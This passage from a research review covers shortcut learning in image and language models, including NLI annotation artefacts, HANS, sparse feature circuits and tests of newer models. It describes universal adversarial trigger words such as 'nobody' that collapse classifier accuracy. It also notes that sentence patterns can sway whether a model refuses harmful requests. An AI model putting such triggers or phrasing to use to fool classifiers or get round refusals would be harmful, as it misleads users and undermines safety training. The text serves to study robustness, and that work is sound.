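The less biased networks had lower average persistence on all ten tasks, but on some the difference was small compared with the variation between networks. For judging whether a person looks young, the average was 0.089 for the less biased networks and 0.095 for the others. The two kinds of network were also trained differently, so the loops may partly reflect the training method rather than the shortcut. Comparing networks trained in the same way on data with and without a shortcut would help separate these effects, as the CIFAR-10 test partly does.

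*Be Persistent* describes a way to detect shortcuts and leaves fixing them to future work. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that developers could penalise persistent loops during training, but say that current methods are too slow for large networks. For adversarial examples, they cite earlier detectors based on similar mathematics but run no test of their own. Even if shortcuts and adversarial vulnerability had a similar mathematical signature, that would not show that they have the same cause.

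### Readability and robustness as joint goals

Some researchers address poor interpretability and adversarial vulnerability separately. In a dissertation on trustworthy networks, Losch (2024) makes a network easier to inspect with "semantic bottlenecks", layers trained to represent concepts that people have marked in images. Two other methods in the dissertation address adversarial robustness. The use of separate methods suggests that making features readable is not enough to make a network robust.

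Others report that the goals support each other. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks whose neurons each respond to a single concept are more robust as well as easier to interpret. Superposition undermines this kind of readability, so the result could fit the superposition account without involving shortcuts. The gain in robustness is also relevant here only if it includes resistance to deliberate attacks, which resistance to noise or to new kinds of images doesn't guarantee.

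Gniewkowski comes closer to the missing experiment with a loss function that increases the share of saliency on the annotated object. According to the dissertation's summary, this also improves robustness in black-box tests, where the tester sees only the network's answers, without reducing accuracy. Attackers who can calculate gradients are usually much more effective, so attacking the same networks with PGD would be a stricter test. Dembinsky and colleagues' results suggest also checking how much the networks rely on the object, because saliency can shift onto an object faster than reliance does.

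## Shortcuts and adversarial inputs in language models

Almost all the evidence so far concerns images, where an attacker can change every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. In text, an attacker has to add, remove or replace whole words or characters, and a reader can see each change. A perturbation budget for text might therefore be one extra word, and it is often less clear that the true label stays the same. Shortcuts are easier to study in text, though, because many of them are words that researchers can read and count.

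### Words that give away the answer

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labeled "neutral"). To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers had crowd workers write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits left clues to the correct label in the hypotheses. They call these clues annotation artefacts. A simple classifier that never saw the premise chose the right label for 67% of test examples in SNLI and about 53% in MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

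Workers often contradicted a premise by adding a negation or by writing that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. They wrote entailed sentences by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". They often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. The example in the SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since it contained the words "animals" and "outdoors" and a clause about catching a stick.

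Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word points to a class by its pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}.$$

The value is zero if the word is equally common in every class and rises as the word becomes concentrated in one. None of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses, so the classifier must have combined many clues.

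The success of a hypothesis-only classifier shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a network that reads both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They attribute most of the networks' success to the easy examples, but these make up two thirds of the test set, so even a network that ignored the shortcut would get most of its correct answers from them. The 21-point gap is better evidence that the network uses the shortcut, although some hard examples may just have doubtful labels.

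### A test set on which the shortcut fails

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied three shortcut rules that a network might use. Each rule predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis overlaps with the premise in a particular way. The table shows how many MultiNLI training examples agree with each rule and how many contradict it. Each row includes the examples in the rows below it.

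| The hypothesis... | Agree | Contradict | Case where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

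The first rule is right in 89% of the cases it covers. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A network could handle these with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever that pattern appears, without learning anything about who did what to whom.

The researchers then generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the rules are right half the time. They tested four networks that did well on MultiNLI's own test set, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among the best at the task. All four nearly always predicted "entailment". Their accuracy was almost perfect where the rules work, but in most cases below 10% where the rules fail, compared with 50% for random guessing.

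BERT got every example wrong in which the subject and object were swapped. It probably had the information it needed, because Goldberg had found in 2019 that the same model was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem. BERT seems to have represented the core feature but underused it, like the image networks that Tsoy and Konstantinov studied.

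A survey by Du and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), attributes shortcut learning to skewed datasets, the models and how they learn. It mostly covers models with fewer than a billion parameters. In one experiment it describes, a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, resisted the overlap shortcut when researchers only prompted it, but adopted the shortcut as they fine-tuned it on more labelled examples. This is good evidence that the model learned to rely on overlap from the labelled dataset rather than from general training on text.

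The survey is less useful for testing whether shortcuts cause adversarial weakness, because it makes the link between the two true by definition. It defines shortcut learning as heavy reliance on non-robust features, and it describes those features as both failing on new distributions and vulnerable to attack.

### Trigger words

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence for the second link in text. A trigger is a short sequence of words or characters that pushes a model towards a particular answer when added to almost any input. For SNLI, a single word at the start of the hypothesis was enough. The table gives the accuracy of three networks.

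| True label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The researchers found these words using only the first two networks, but the third was about as easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues would expect this, because all three had learned from the same artefacts.

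The trigger words closely matched those artefacts, and "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues also tried words chosen only for their association with contradiction in the training data. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced the DA network's accuracy on entailment examples to between 1.5% and 3.8%. A known shortcut in the data therefore predicted what would fool the network, and no experiment on natural photographs has shown this link so clearly.

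However, it isn't always clear that the true label stays the same. A hypothesis that begins with "nobody" is ungrammatical, and a reader might take it as a denial. The word "tv" isn't a negation, but a reader might still doubt that a premise that doesn't mention television entails a hypothesis that does. An attack on film reviews largely avoids this problem because it used three words with no obvious sentiment. They reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. But the researchers did not trace those words to artefacts in the review dataset, so this attack has a weaker connection to a known shortcut than the others.

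Contradiction examples were much harder to attack. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because the networks recognise entailment mainly by overlap with the premise, which a fixed word can't increase in every pair. The colour shortcut that Moayeri and colleagues planted similarly protected image networks, because small changes could not reverse it. Relying on a shortcut makes a model easy to fool only if the attacker's permitted changes can alter the cue the model uses.

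Artefacts explain less about triggers for reading comprehension, where a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SQuAD, a dataset for this task, "because" often comes just before the answer to a "why" question, and it appeared in a trigger. But a trigger for "who" questions contained "how", which never appears in the four words before the answer to a "who" question in SQuAD. Triggers built only from strongly associated words worked barely better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer alone.

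Another shortcut explains more of the result. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, the triggers worked on 96% of "why" questions and all "who", "when" and "where" questions. The model seems to have selected text that fitted the type of question and made too little use of the rest of the question. Counting words in the dataset would not have revealed this shortcut.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

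In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a less obvious shortcut in later language models, which learn from far more varied text. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If geography questions often share one template, a model might learn to give a geographical answer whenever that template appears. In their example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

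To control the correlation, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names. Each kind of relation, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, had its own template. They then tested the models on each relation with its own template and with one from another subject area. They also varied the wording in four ways. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

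| Wording | Usual template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by about half when the template came from another area, and larger models were not consistently better. With the usual template, the model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so the meaning of those words hardly mattered. But the template alone wasn't enough, because the model rarely gave the expected answer when the words were random.

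Shaib and colleagues show that models can learn a correlation between a template and a relation, but not that models choose it over a better cue. They deliberately used neutral wording that indicated only that two things were related. This left the template as one of the few signs of which relation a statement was about, so it was sensible for a model to use it.

A second test used models as their developers released them, on sentiment and inference tasks from a public instruction dataset. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in the sentiment task, OLMo-2's accuracy was 0.85 on templates classed as familiar and 0.48 on the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

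Part of this gap follows from how the study classified templates. It counted a template as familiar for an input if the model had answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as unfamiliar if the model had answered wrongly. A model that makes consistent mistakes will therefore do worse on unfamiliar templates even after a few words change, whatever caused the mistakes. Shaib and colleagues also call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm that these models had been trained on the dataset. Adam Zewe's account for MIT News is less cautious, reporting that even the most powerful models can make this mistake.

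Shaib and colleagues also found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, which suggests that safety training may partly depend on how a request is phrased.

### Removing a gender cue

Text also provides a good test of the link between shortcuts and poor interpretability. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find and remove a shortcut in a classifier. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

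They separated the model's activations into features and estimated how much each one mattered by asking what would happen if it were zero:

$$\text{effect of feature } a = m(x\mid a=0)-m(x).$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's loss on biography $x$. Calculating this separately for every feature would be slow, so they approximated it with gradients. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects, then read the passages that activated each one and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

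The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means its answers are no longer correlated with gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
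| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Although it was retrained on the original, biased data, the classifier almost matched one trained on balanced data. Unlike group DRO and last-layer retraining, this method does not need examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree. The language model evidently already represented the profession well enough.

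The comparison with neurons matters most for the third link. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so the researchers couldn't judge which ones to remove. They chose 55 using the balanced data instead, and the neuron version still did much worse despite this unfair advantage. The researchers could therefore recognise the shortcut in the features but not in the neurons. This fits the superposition account, in which opacity comes from how a network stores its features. If the shortcut itself had caused the opacity, separating the features should not have made it so easy to recognise.

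The experiment favoured the method in some ways. Gender is a familiar concept, unlike the faint patterns that fool image networks. The researchers had also designed the test, so they knew which unintended cue to expect, although the method doesn't require this knowledge. The autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, where other cues could remain. The tests measured generalisation, so they don't show whether the edited classifier was harder to fool.

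A language model can stop showing a shortcut in its answers while still encoding it internally. In their survey, Du and colleagues describe an analysis in which language models trained to avoid a bias encoded more of that bias in their hidden layers. The models' answers may have improved because of changes to the final classifier, much as in last-layer retraining.

### What is known about current models

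The inference networks that Wallace and colleagues attacked were small even for 2019, and Pythia-70M is far smaller than the models people now use. Tests of newer models mostly concern the first link, and their results are mixed.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns or all the verbs from inference examples and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. The table shows the share that remained after the nouns were deleted. RTE is an older inference dataset, and ANLI's creators collected examples that had fooled earlier models.

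| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 34% | 38% |

With the nouns removed, the fine-tuned model kept the largest share of its advantage over chance on MultiNLI, as expected if fine-tuning teaches a model that dataset's artefacts. The newer models still kept between 36% and 56% of theirs. The remaining words can carry legitimate evidence, and a model may have memorised public test examples, which both weaken the evidence for shortcuts. On the other two datasets, the fine-tuned model was near the bottom of the range.

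*BenchMarker* (2026) applies a modern version of the hypothesis-only test, asking three strong language models to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Models were much more accurate on questions they could answer this way, but slightly less accurate on those that the toolkit identified as containing shortcuts. Answering correctly without the question therefore does not prove that there is a shortcut, since a model may infer the question from the options.

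*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do worse at inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words, and suggested that word overlap may explain the models' strong results. But sentences with less overlap also tended to be longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

Other tests found little reliance on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to predict how susceptible different groups are to misinformation. When training had adjusted only the final part of each model, removing a shortcut hardly ever changed the answers. Training all the parameters made the models somewhat more sensitive, and Qwen changed its answer in 11% of cases on one dataset. These results cover one narrow task and cues that the researchers had already identified.

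In some applications, people can exploit a shortcut without any technical attack. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) studies systems that grade learners' spoken English. The grades correlated with some exploitable features more strongly than human grades would justify, so a learner could raise a score without speaking better English. The systems used ModernBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which are much smaller than current general-purpose models.

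Users can sometimes reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without retraining the model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines a model's answers to several versions of the same input, each with a different value of the shortcut. This substantially reduced reliance on the shortcut, but the user has to know the shortcut and its possible values beforehand. Marks and colleagues' method can reveal a cue that nobody named in advance, but it requires sparse autoencoders for the model in question, which take a lot of computation to train.
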